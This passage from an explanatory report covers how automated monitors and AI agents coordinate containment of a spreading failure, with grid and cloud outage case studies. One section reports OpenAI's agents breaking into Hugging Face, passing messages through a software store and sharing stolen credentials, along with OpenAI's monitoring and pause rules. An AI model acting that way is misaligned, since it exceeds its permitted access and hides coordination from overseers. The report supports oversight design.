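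The wording of an order can determine whether it needs agreement. If two monitors each order the account service to halve the log-on rate, the rate falls to a quarter. If each orders a limit of ten log-ons a minute, the second order changes nothing. Small actions can also add up. If each of the 1,000 monitors wrongly paused a job on one machine, 5% of the company's machines would be affected, so standing authority should include a limit on the total at each site.

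A reversible action can still cause harm. The account service can restore an account in seconds, but a payroll job that failed in the meantime may have missed the bank's deadline.

For actions in the middle of the table, the company can compare the harm from acting wrongly with the harm from waiting. Suppose wrongly suspending the account does as much harm as damaging twenty machines, and a person would always make the right choice. If that person takes five minutes, a real incident damages about seven more machines in the meantime, so automatic suspension is better only if the incident has at least about a three in four chance of being real. If the person takes thirty minutes, a real incident damages about 470 more machines, and a chance of about 4% is enough. How much standing authority to grant therefore depends on how fast people respond, and it may be reasonable to grant more at night.

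Restarting a process deserves more caution than stopping it. If one monitor can pause the process, but both the coordinator and a second system must agree to resume it, then a mistaken pause causes some delay, and a mistaken restart happens only when both systems are wrong.

### When a person has to decide

In September 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on cyber defence, published Dave Chismon's *One does not simply defend agentically*, a framework for rating the risk of defensive actions. It begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. Attackers mainly need a working exploit, while defenders also need permission to change systems that other people rely on.

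According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the framework helps defenders estimate how risky actions are and find the lowest-risk ones to automate, often those that advise a human instead of changing a system directly. Starting there is sensible, but the company would still have to wait for someone to wake up and read the advice.

Chismon also warns that defenders need better ways to prove that a "low-risk" action really is low risk. He suggests, for example, using AI to analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which its clients connect. In the invented company, suspending the account might look safe because only three legitimate jobs have used it this week, but a fourth job that runs once a month wouldn't appear in this week's logs.

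The main argument for automatic action is speed. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of Forescout argues that defence at human speed will struggle against attackers who use AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses. He also warns that in hospitals and other critical settings, a wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. Forescout sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in automation, but the time budget supports his point about speed when a failure spreads quickly.

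Automatic action is also harder to supervise. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports a warning that problems are harder to spot when AI agents act faster than humans can review. A person who reviews actions only after they are complete has less control than one who sets limits beforehand, because other systems may have acted on the result before the reviewer objects.

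The UK government's planned Cyber Shield would use standing authority on a national scale. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, system owners would authorise AI agents to make significant changes in real time, and each organisation would keep control of its own agents. Agents in different organisations would need ways to identify and trust each other. The NCSC still has to test the agents with defenders in government and critical industries.

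Someone must be able to withdraw whatever authority AI agents have. The NCSC's interim advice, reported in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, is that an organisation should always be able to halt its agents immediately when it detects an incident or someone reports one. In the same article, Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx adds that this has to be possible "without a meeting".

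### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set a time limit for ruling out alerts from its monitors, which examine AI agents' written reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

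The rule changes the outcome when nobody is sure. On 27 June, on-call staff at OpenAI traced an alert to agents that were using a software store as a message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop. Because the alert was genuine, the same finding would have led to a pause under the new rule, provided the alert was severe enough to page the teams. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people paged don't respond, which would cover a deadline that passes while everyone is asleep.

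If notification and assessment each took the full 30 minutes, the pause would come after an hour, by which time the clean-up process would have spread from 4 machines to about 9,000. OpenAI's incident developed over days, and the company claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. A pause an hour after that page would have been fast enough, but an hour might have been too slow later in the incident. According to OpenAI's timeline, on 11 July 29 minutes passed between an agent uploading a malicious file to Hugging Face and agents sharing the stolen credentials with each other.

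A pause is a good default for an evaluation, because it mostly wastes computing time and delays the results. It would be a worse default for a system that controls a hospital's ventilation. OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify other affected organisations and approve restarting. If a company names only who can stop an activity, people may hesitate to stop it because they don't know who can restart it.

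### One chain of command

Emergency services have long experience in deciding who is in charge. In autumn 1970, wildfires in California killed sixteen people, and the many fire agencies had trouble working together because they used different terms, radio systems and command structures. Over the next decade, federal, state and local agencies developed the Incident Command System, which gives each incident one commander and each responder one supervisor. A supervisor normally has three to seven subordinates, and five is recommended. If several agencies have legal authority over an incident, their representatives command jointly and agree on one set of objectives, so responders still receive a single set of orders.

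Much of this carries over to software. If each responder accepts orders from only one coordinator, two coordinators can't give the account service conflicting orders to suspend and restore the same account. The first qualified person to arrive at a fire takes command until someone else formally takes over. Similarly, the first monitor to detect a failure could act as coordinator until the voting servers choose one. A departing commander briefs the successor, and everyone learns who is now in charge. In Raft, the new leader's up-to-date log serves the purpose of the briefing, and numbered terms let servers identify the current leader.

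The recommended number of subordinates doesn't apply to automated monitors, because it reflects how many people one person can supervise. With five subordinates per supervisor, the company would need five levels below the coordinator to reach 1,000 monitors. If each level took thirty seconds to pass on an order, the last monitors would receive it after two and a half minutes, whereas a hub can reach all of them in about a second.

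But a coordinator that has to interpret each report can handle only a limited number of responders. Suppose an AI model takes an average of five seconds to read a report and reply, and each responder reports about once a minute. The queueing formula used earlier for the hub gives an average reply time of 10 seconds with six responders, 30 seconds with ten and a minute with eleven, while with twelve the queue keeps growing.

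The limit is lower still for a person who approves AI agents' requests. If each request takes two minutes to judge and each agent makes one every ten minutes, five agents would occupy that person completely. Even with four, an average request would take ten minutes to get an answer, twice the time budgeted for a decision. Standing authority for mild actions would reduce the number of requests, so the person could supervise more agents and answer the rest sooner.

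## Choosing how many systems respond and which

Once the company has chosen its actions, the coordinator has 30 seconds in the invented time budget to assign them to responders. Only the account service can suspend the account, but many systems could save the logs, look for copies of the process that are still running, or list the files it has deleted. The coordinator could assign five, fifty, or all 1,000 monitors to that work.

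### Why more responders can be slower

Responders that share a job also wait for each other and have to keep each other informed. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, analyses a formula for these costs that he first published in 1993 to predict how a computer's output changes as it gains processors. For N responders, the output compared with that of one is:

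C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + kN(N − 1))

The coefficient a measures contention, the time responders lose queueing for something only one of them can use at a time, such as a locked file. The coefficient k measures the time they spend keeping their information consistent. This time grows faster than contention as responders are added, because every pair may have to exchange data, and N responders form N(N − 1)/2 pairs.

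If k is zero, adding responders never reduces output, which levels off at 1/a. If k is greater than zero, output peaks at N = √((1 − a)/k) and then falls. Gunther compares this with Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

The values a = 0.05 and k = 0.001 in the table are illustrative, not measured. The last column gives the time for a job that would take one responder an hour.

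| Responders | Output compared with one | Time (min) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0 | 60 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| 31 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 63 |

Output peaks near 31 responders. A hundred responders get slightly less done than ten, and all 1,000 would be slower than one working alone. The company should probably use about 20, because adding eleven more would increase output by only 5%.

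The peak's position depends heavily on k. The peak would be at about 10 responders if k were ten times as large, and at about 97 if k were a tenth as large. The company would therefore have to time drills with teams of different sizes and fit the formula to the results. Teams of AI agents would need their own measurements. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) notes that few researchers other than Gunther have studied what happens beyond the peak, so there is little published experience to draw on.

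The kind of work matters as much as the number of responders. Gunther lists text searches and read-only queries as work that is barely slowed by contention or by keeping data consistent, and updates to shared records as work that is slowed by both. All 1,000 monitors can search their own machines for the script at once, but only a few systems should change account permissions or edit the incident record.

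Output also depends on timing. Gunther shows that the formula gives the lowest output to expect, which occurs when all the responders make their requests at the same moment. Spreading requests to the log server over a few seconds would help, unless the action works only when all the responders take it together, as with massed artillery fire.

### Matching responders to tasks

The coordinator doesn't need a selection procedure when only one system can do the task. For example, it sends an order to suspend an account straight to the account service.

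A coordinator can collect every candidate's estimates and calculate the best overall assignment, which is called central optimisation. Suppose responder A could save the logs in 10 seconds or move the legitimate jobs to a new account in 20, while responder B would need 12 seconds for the logs and 60 for the jobs. If A saves the logs and B moves the jobs, the work takes 60 seconds. If they swap tasks, it takes 20. Standard methods can solve the same problem for 100 responders and 100 tasks in well under a second, but the quality of the assignment depends on the estimates, which may be out of date during an incident.

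A coordinator that doesn't know how busy the responders are can ask for bids. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, sets out a procedure with three steps:

1. The system with a task to assign, which Smith calls the manager, announces it. The announcement contains a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must include and a deadline.
2. Idle systems that meet the conditions rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best.
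3. The manager awards the task to the best bidder. If a good enough bid arrives early, it makes the award without waiting for the deadline.

The winning bidder can divide its task and announce the parts in the same way. Smith tried the method in a simulated sensor network for mapping vehicle traffic. Bidding let each manager select sensors of different types spread across its area, and let each sensor choose the nearest manager.

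With 100 candidates, finding one responder takes up to 201 messages: 100 announcements, 100 bids and an award. If the task requires access to the scheduler's log, which only eight monitors have, only those eight bid and the total falls to 109. Preparing the bids may take longer than sending them. An AI agent that spends five seconds estimating how well it could do a task uses a sixth of the time allowed for assignment.

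The manager may receive no bids because the qualified systems are all busy, because they rank other tasks higher, or because no system meets the conditions. Smith therefore lets the manager demand an immediate reply giving the reason. If every system is busy, the manager can wait and try again, but if none qualifies, it has to relax the conditions.

A system may also win more than one task. In Smith's version, it does them in the order the awards arrive, so an urgent search could wait behind a trivial one. Letting systems refuse an award would prevent this but require at least one more message per award. Smith left out refusals to avoid the extra messages, but each message takes a millisecond, so the delay is acceptable for the company.

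If a responder fails, the manager can announce its task again. If responders report every five seconds and the manager treats two missed reports as a failure, the ten-second delay would do little harm with the clean-up process. The silent responder may still be working, though, so the task should be safe for two systems to do. The incident record should list every award so a new coordinator can take over the tasks if the manager fails.

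Responders can also divide the work without a manager. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, present two such methods for fleets of autonomous vehicles. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) describes a version of the simpler one. Each robot keeps a table of the highest bid it has made or received for each task. It bids on the best task for which it can beat the recorded bid, then tells the others which entries have changed. A higher bid replaces a lower one, and a fixed rule settles ties. A robot that finds it has lost its task gives it up and can bid again.

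In the second method, each robot bids on an ordered bundle of tasks. If another robot outbids it on one task, it also gives up all the later tasks in its bundle, because it valued them assuming it would do the lost task first. This suits robots planning a route but matters less for software, which doesn't have to travel between tasks.

*Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) states that the bundle method guarantees an assignment whose total score is at least half the best possible. This guarantee doesn't limit when the last task finishes, which is often what matters in an incident. In the example with the logs and the jobs, both responders would bid on the logs first, the faster one would win, and the work would take 60 seconds instead of 20.

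Responders need time to share their bids. Suppose each of 100 responders sends a message to each of four neighbours every 0.2 seconds, and no two responders are more than five links apart. The highest bid for one task reaches everyone within five rounds, which takes one second and 2,000 messages. Settling ten tasks one after another could take 50 rounds, or ten seconds. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm* cites a variant in which robots broadcast only after certain events, which cut communication by 52% with equally good assignments.

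This method has no central coordinator that could fail, but a crashed responder can leave its winning bid in the other responders' tables, so nobody else takes the task. Each bid should therefore expire unless the bidder renews it. Tasks that appear or change midway also cause trouble, according to *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026), and a spreading failure keeps producing new tasks.

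The table compares the cost of finding one responder among 100 candidates.

| Method | Messages | Time | If the responder fails |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Direct order, with a reply | 2 | 0.002 s | The coordinator tries another, if there is one |
| Central optimisation | 101 | 0.1 s | The coordinator recalculates |
| Contract Net | Up to 201 | 0.2 s, plus preparing bids | The manager announces the task again |
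| Auction with local consensus | 2,000 | 1 s | Others bid once its claim expires |

The company can use direct orders for most containment actions and ask for bids when several systems could do the work. A local auction is most useful at a site that has lost contact with the coordinator. *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that most auction methods can reach an assignment without conflicts even if the agents have different information about the situation. But the agents still have to exchange bids, so if a network partition separates two groups, both may take the same task.

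Some tasks need two systems. *Tracking mulitple targets with multiple radars using Distributed Auctions* (2023) uses one auction to choose a main radar for each target and another to choose an optional second radar. The company could use a second auction to find either a backup for each responder or a monitor built on a different model to check the responder's work.

### Volunteering without messages

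If many systems can do a task equally well, each can decide at random whether to respond, without negotiation. Suppose 100 systems receive an alert and each responds with 5% probability. On average five respond, and between two and nine do so about 93% of the time. The chance that none respond is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Raising the probability to 7% adds two responders on average and cuts the chance of no response to about 0.07%.

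The right response probability depends on how many systems receive the alert. If all 1,000 monitors received it and each responded with 5% probability, about fifty would respond. If a network partition kept the alert from all but forty of them, there would be a 13% chance that none responded.

The systems also need independent random numbers. If all 100 started their random number generators from the same value, as copies of the first version of the Code Red worm did, none would volunteer 95% of the time, and all 100 would volunteer the rest of the time.

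A few messages make the method more reliable. Each system can wait a random time of up to ten seconds, then respond and notify the others, unless it has already received a message that another has started. With 100 systems, the first starts after about 0.1 seconds. If its message takes 0.2 seconds to reach the others, about two more start in the meantime, so the team stays small. At least one system responds unless all of them have failed.

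Alternatively, each system can calculate the same ranking from the systems' names and the incident's identifier, and the first five respond. Exactly five will respond if every system has the same list of members and the first five are all working. An attacker who knew the formula could work out which five to disable, so the calculation should include a secret.

None of these methods takes account of skill or access, and volunteers may repeat each other's work. The methods suit tasks such as checking a copy of the first monitor's logs, but would be a bad way to decide which system restores an account.

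### Keeping systems at their posts

The fifth site has 100 monitors for 2,000 machines, so each watches 20. If each could watch 25 for an hour or two, 80 monitors could cover the whole site and the other 20 would be free to respond. Before an incident begins, the company can calculate this limit, but it also has to give the 80 monitors access to the extra machines.

The company also needs to keep some responders in reserve, because watching for a second incident is of little use if nobody is free to deal with it. Under the scalability formula, keeping a reserve may delay the first response only slightly. Suppose 40 responders are free and the work would take one of them an hour. With the illustrative values of a and k, all 40 would finish in about 6.8 minutes and 20 would finish in about 7.0, so holding half of them back would add 14 seconds.

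Suppose a second failure of the same size begins at the same time, and both double every five minutes until the work is done. Without a reserve, work on the second failure can't start until the first team finishes, and the failure grows about 6.5-fold before it ends. With 20 responders held back, it grows about 2.6-fold. Holding them back makes the first failure grow only about 3% more, so the reserve is worth keeping if the chance of a second failure is above roughly 2%.

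The company should keep some systems in reserve at least until it knows what caused the first incident, because the same cause may produce another. An attacker can start a conspicuous failure as a decoy and choose the moment for the real attack. If the company thinks there is one chance in ten that the first incident is deliberate, and that half of such attackers would use it as a diversion, the chance of a second attack is 5%. One faulty update can also cause several failures within minutes. Coincidence alone wouldn't justify the reserve, since if incidents occurred at random about once a day, the chance of another beginning within seven minutes would be about 0.5%.

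Which systems are held in reserve matters as much as how many. The reserve should include a system with access to each critical service and some monitors at every site. If the company has monitors built on different models, it should hold back some of each, so that an error shared by all monitors built on one model doesn't affect the whole reserve. Choosing part of the reserve at random makes it harder for an attacker to predict which systems will be busy.

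If a second incident appears, the coordinator should send the reserve and then build a new reserve. Taking ten of the twenty responders off the first incident would reduce the total output there by only about a quarter.

The coordinator should also limit the size of the first response. Otherwise an attacker could use up the reserve by making one incident produce more and more alerts. A fixed limit of 20 responders, which only the coordinator or a person can raise, would prevent the noisiest incident from automatically getting the most help.

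### When help arrives unasked

Disaster researchers have long studied what happens when too many helpers turn up. In 1957, Charles Fritz and J. H. Mathewson described *convergence*, the movement of people, information and supplies towards a disaster, and warned that it could seriously hinder organised relief. They sorted the people who converge into five groups: returning residents, relatives looking for news, helpers, the curious and those hoping to profit.

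Kendra and Wachtendorf (2002), in *Rebel Food…Renegade Supplies*, found all five in New York after the attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. They drew on more than 750 hours of observation, which began within 48 hours of the attack. More volunteers came than officials believed they needed. Police officers and firefighters came from across the country without being sent, and officials had trouble checking people's professional qualifications. The site was small and dangerous, so only a limited number of people could work there safely. Because nobody knew whether another attack would follow, every stranger was also a security risk, and officials tightened the identification rules almost twice a day in the first week.

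In software, the equivalent of the crowded site is a shared service that responders need. Suppose all 1,000 monitors receive the alert about the clean-up process, and each responds by running ten searches on a log server that can handle 100 searches a second. The server then has 100 seconds of work waiting, and the coordinator's search could be stuck behind all of it unless it has priority.

Other kinds of convergence also have software equivalents. Programs that lost their connection when the account was suspended may all try to reconnect as soon as it is restored, like residents returning after a disaster. Systems that repeatedly poll the coordinator for updates are like anxious relatives seeking news. An intruder may also pose as a helper to gain access.

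Some helpers are worth letting in. *Strength of a City*, an essay from the US Social Science Research Council, describes how outside organisations and spontaneous groups added to the city's capacity, including in search and rescue. Kendra and Wachtendorf found that the volunteers who gained access usually had an obviously useful skill and needed little supervision. For example, mapping specialists from local colleges made maps from aerial and satellite data, and a military reserve officer became an invaluable assistant to a senior official.

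*Reconsidering Convergence and Converger Legitimacy* (Kendra and Wachtendorf, 2003) links each group's access to the response with how legitimate others considered the group. The company can settle much of the question of access before an incident by deciding which systems may help and with what. It should still accept unrequested evidence, because a monitor at the eighth site may find a copy of the process that the coordinator didn't know to look for. Monitors should need the coordinator's permission to take unrequested actions or run heavy searches of shared services.

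Helpers also need somewhere to offer their services without getting in the way. New York directed volunteers to a central site, and the Dutch Red Cross developed an online platform called Ready2Help. *Are you Ready2Help?* (Schmidt, Wolbers and colleagues, 2017) examines the platform as a way to manage volunteers both online and at the scene. Smith's protocol has a similar feature for busy networks, where frequent task announcements would add to the traffic. An idle system sends a message describing what it can do, and a manager with a suitable task awards the task to that system directly. A monitor in the invented company could do the same and keep monitoring until it receives an order.

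The comparison with disasters is imperfect in two ways. Officials in New York worried about offending people they turned away, but a company can refuse a monitor's help without offending anyone. Volunteers also took hours or days to arrive, which gave officials time to improvise rules. A thousand monitors can converge on a log server within a second of an alert, so the limits must already be in their software.

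## Containing the failure without causing another

The time budget leaves 120 seconds for responders to carry out their orders. Each action takes something away from the rest of the company, such as a machine, an account or spare capacity, so a response that stops one failure can cause another.

### Choosing an action

The table lists the company's choices for the clean-up process, from the mildest to the most drastic.

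| Action | What justifies it | What it disrupts | Evidence it may destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe more: search for the script, keep fuller logs | One unconfirmed alert | Little, apart from extra load | Old logs, if new ones overwrite them |
| Slow down: limit the account's log-ons | One credible alert | Some jobs run late | Almost none |
| Isolate: cut a machine off from the network | Signs of a copy on that machine | Everything that depends on the machine | Live connections, logs not yet sent |
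| Revoke credentials: suspend the account | Evidence that the copies share the account | Every job that uses the account | The list of open sessions |
| Shut down: switch the machine off | Damage that continues after isolation | Everything on the machine | The contents of its memory |
| Roll back: restore the machine from a backup | A known cause and starting time | All work since the backup | Files and logs written since the backup |

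An action's reach matters as much as its type. Isolating three machines is a smaller step than suspending an account that jobs use at all ten sites, but isolating the whole fifth site may be a larger one. The company can take all six actions because it has authority over all ten sites.

The company should normally isolate a machine before shutting it down. Isolation stops the spread and preserves the machine's memory, which may hold the only record of the credentials the process was using. If the failure is a misbehaving AI agent, the memory may also hold the text the agent was working from. Copying 32 gigabytes of memory over a gigabit connection takes about 256 seconds. If the company copied the memory before isolating the machine, the number of affected machines would grow 1.8-fold during the copying. If it first cuts every connection except one to the server that stores the evidence,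 the failure can't spread from that machine while the memory is copied. The process would still be deleting files on the machine, so a responder should pause it too.

Suspending the account may not stop copies that have already logged on. If each log-on stays valid for an hour, they can continue for up to an hour unless the account service also ends their open sessions.

To roll back safely, the company has to know when the failure began, because any backup made after that may contain the faulty script. It also has to remove the script from the scheduler before rolling back, or the scheduler will install it again. If the last good backup dates from midnight, each restored machine loses two hours of legitimate work.

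### How correct actions combine into a wider failure

Two systems can undo each other's work indefinitely. A monitor stops the clean-up process, but the scheduler restarts any job that ends unexpectedly. If the monitor takes 20 seconds to find each new copy and the scheduler takes 5 seconds to replace it, the process runs 80% of the time, and each system records 144 successful actions an hour. Giving every resource one owner prevents this. If only the scheduler may start and stop its jobs, the monitor has to send the scheduler a request to stop the process, and the scheduler can then leave it stopped.

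Retries alone can block a service. Suppose the account service can process 100 log-ons a second, and 1,000 programs lost their connections when it suspended the account. When it restores the account, all 1,000 try to log on at once, and any program that gets no reply within five seconds tries again. The first 500 succeed. The other 500 requests time out but stay in the queue, so the service spends the next five seconds processing requests that no program is waiting for. By the time it reaches the second attempts, those have timed out too. The service is now fully busy but completes no log-ons, which engineers call congestive collapse.

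Random delays would prevent the programs from overloading the service. If each program waited a random time of up to 20 seconds before its first attempt, about 50 requests would arrive each second, half of what the service can handle. The service should also discard requests more than five seconds old.

Removing slow systems can overload the healthy ones. Suppose ten servers are running at 80% of capacity and a monitor takes any slow server out of service. When it removes one, the other nine run at 89%, and by the queueing formula used earlier for the hub, their average reply takes 1.8 times as long. If that is slow enough for the monitor to remove another under the same rule, the remaining eight have no spare capacity and soon become slow enough to remove as well. In general, if n servers are each busy a fraction ρ of the time, the number removed must stay below n(1 − ρ), which here allows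 only one.

A limit on removals can also slow a correct response. If monitors may isolate at most 2% of a site's machines, they can isolate 40 of the 2,000 at the fifth site, which is enough to cover the 15 machines in the time budget. But if the process spread unchecked, it would reach 40 machines after about 27 minutes, and someone would then have to raise the limit.

Making an action safe to repeat protects against duplicate orders but not late ones, such as an order to limit log-ons that arrives after the coordinator has lifted the limit. A version check blocks late orders. The account service numbers each change to an account's settings and accepts an order only if it refers to the latest number. The service must compare the numbers as it makes the change, because an earlier check may be out of date.

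Temporary blocks should expire unless the coordinator renews them. Otherwise, a coordinator that fails could leave machines cut off for days. But the company shouldn't let a block expire automatically if nothing else is containing the failure. If the account's suspension lapsed while a copy was still running, the process would start spreading again.

### AWS, October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, two copies of the same automated program interfered with each other and made DynamoDB, a major Amazon database service, unreachable. The fault was in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to DNS, the directory that translates a service's name into the network addresses of its machines.

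A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, each work independently to put the latest plan into effect. The outage developed in five steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then met unusually long delays while applying it.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applied one of these everywhere and started a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
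3. The first Enactor, still relying on its original check, overwrote the new plan for DynamoDB's main address with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. This removed every network address from DynamoDB's directory entry.
5. The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped all the Enactors from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

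A version check at the moment of each change would have prevented the outage, as would a rule against deleting a plan that is in use. Using a single Enactor would have been another solution, but AWS ran three so that it could keep working if one failed. A lease that let one Enactor at a time make changes would preserve most of that benefit, but the directory would still have to check the version.

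The engineers took 50 minutes to find the cause and had restored the directory entries by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the outage began. Customers regained access over the next 15 minutes, as old copies of the entries expired.

The recovery then caused its own failures. AWS uses a management program to keep a lease on each physical server that hosts customers' virtual machines. The program needs DynamoDB to check each server every few minutes. Many leases therefore expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and the program queued more work to retry them. This was the same kind of collapse as in the account-service example, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting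 some of the program's hosts, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease.

The next problem was lost capacity. An automatic health-check system tests the equipment that distributes customers' traffic and takes failing parts out of service. It began testing new virtual machines before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment alternately failed and passed. The extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic switch between data-centre zones that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic switching, and the connection errors stopped. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove in this way, the kind of limit the ten servers needed.

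AWS's support site moved to another region as intended, but it locked out legitimate users because one of its fallbacks failed. The site could bypass an account-information system that didn't respond, but its designers hadn't planned for that system to send invalid responses, which is what happened.

These events support using version checks, retry limits and removal limits in any group of automated responders. They are weaker evidence about how monitors should reach a joint judgement, because the Enactors were copies of one program that followed numbered plans and never had to interpret conflicting reports.

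### North America, August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada, according to the *Interim Report* (2003) of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. The blackout began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had lost its alarm system without knowing it. The task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructs what happened.

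FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The control-room computers continued to collect valid measurements but raised no alarms, and the operators took this to mean that the grid was healthy. When the server running the software failed at 14:41, a backup automatically took over its programs, including the stalled alarm software, and failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the first server at 15:08 and confirmed that all its programs were running. The alarms still didn't work, but the staff didn't ask the control room about them.

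Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off, although none was carrying more than 93% of its emergency limit. Other organisations had some of the evidence. American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, called FirstEnergy at 14:32 about a brief interruption on a shared line, and FirstEnergy's operators said they had seen nothing. After a second call at 15:19 got the same answer, American Electric Power decided to treat its own recordings as a "fluke". The regional coordinator received signals that circuit breakers had opened on the first of the three lines, but its software didn't link them to the loss of a line, and its staff discovered the loss only that evening.

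*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a technical report by NERC, which set reliability standards for the grid, found that more than 90 minutes passed before FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect a fault in their alarm system. No procedure specifically required the company to warn its neighbours of such a fault.

At this stage, FirstEnergy lacked an alarm to warn operators that the alarm system itself had failed. If a computer had sent a test alarm through the system every minute, and someone had treated two missing test alarms as a failure, FirstEnergy would have known about the failure in about two minutes. A shared log would also have helped, because the operators kept separate handwritten logs and one of them worked across the hall from the others.

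The task force's modelling indicates that operators could have averted the blackout by deliberately cutting off 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57, about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for doing this and didn't try to do it by hand. American Electric Power had asked for 350 megawatts of relief at 15:35, but the procedure it used usually takes 30 to 60 minutes, and the line it was trying to protect failed within ten.

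At 16:05:57 another major line shut off, and the failure began to spread by itself. The line's protective relay, which disconnects it when voltage and current indicate a short circuit, had responded to a heavy overload as if it were a distant short circuit. This pushed more power onto other lines, where relays with similar settings responded the same way. Another thirteen important lines shut off this way in less than five minutes, and by 16:13 more than 508 generating units had stopped. The task force called these relay settings the "common mode of failure" that accelerated the spread. It estimated that without them an overloaded line might have lasted 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something, which could have given operators time to act.

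The relays needed a better test for overload or a longer delay. But disconnection sometimes helped. Most of New England kept its power because it had separated from the unstable part of the grid and had enough generation, along with fast automatic cuts in demand, to keep supply and demand in balance. If the invented company has to isolate the fifth site, it should check whether the site can run on its own, with its own log server and a local copy of the account records.

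The case also shows that sharing alerts isn't enough. FirstEnergy received accurate reports by telephone but gave more weight to an alarm system that had stopped working. A coordinator should therefore check that a monitor works before using its silence to dismiss another monitor's alert. Automated monitors might have matched the reports faster than people on the telephone did, but the blackout isn't evidence of how well monitors would have judged them.

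### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, power plants disconnected automatically and left continental Spain and Portugal without electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, and its *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first of its kind in Europe. The cause was excessively high voltage, whereas FirstEnergy's lines had been overloaded and had low voltage.

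Alternating-current grids carry reactive power, which does no useful work but sustains the fields that lines and machines need. A surplus raises the voltage, and generators and other equipment have to absorb it. When the voltage passed a generator's limit, its protection disconnected it. The grid then lost the reactive power that the generator had been absorbing, so the voltage rose further and more generators reached their limits. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives these times:

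| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three groups of generators supplied 2,010 megawatts, about 8% of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Spain lost, according to Digital Substation, a trade site. Both countries' emergency systems automatically disconnected customers, but this couldn't stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers helps when there is too little generation. Here it may have pushed the voltage higher, because lightly loaded lines raise voltage and disconnected customers stop absorbing reactive power. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded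 that load shedding on its own grid had worked correctly, though the company has an interest in how others judge its conduct. If that is right, the safeguard worked as designed but could not contain this kind of failure.

An earlier response had also reduced the room for error. Power had been oscillating between parts of the grid that morning. The French and Spanish operators damped the oscillations with measures that raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because voltage was low during the oscillations. Spain's operators had to reconnect these by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use.

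The generators were set to disconnect at voltages too close to those the grid allowed. ENTSO-E gives the upper limit in Spain as 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Meyer-Tien reports in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators could switch off at 435 or 440, which left a margin of five kilovolts at most. ENTSO-E also found that many protection settings didn't meet the requirements or didn't suit the grid's needs. A wider margin and automatic control of the reactors would have addressed two of the causes, but the panel found that several causes interacted and none alone explains the blackout.

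The invented company could create the same problem by giving all its monitors one rule, such as isolating any machine whose log-ons take longer than two seconds. If the account service slowed down, the monitors might isolate thousands of healthy machines at once. Different thresholds, random delays and a limit on how many machines can be isolated at each site would make that less likely. Power plants can't wait as long, because high voltage can damage their equipment.

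Better communication might not have saved the Iberian grid. Only 24 seconds passed between the first disconnection in the table and the loss of the lines to France and Morocco. A hub could have delivered an order in that time, but the order would have helped only if engineers had already installed equipment that could respond to it and lower the voltage.

### Standing down

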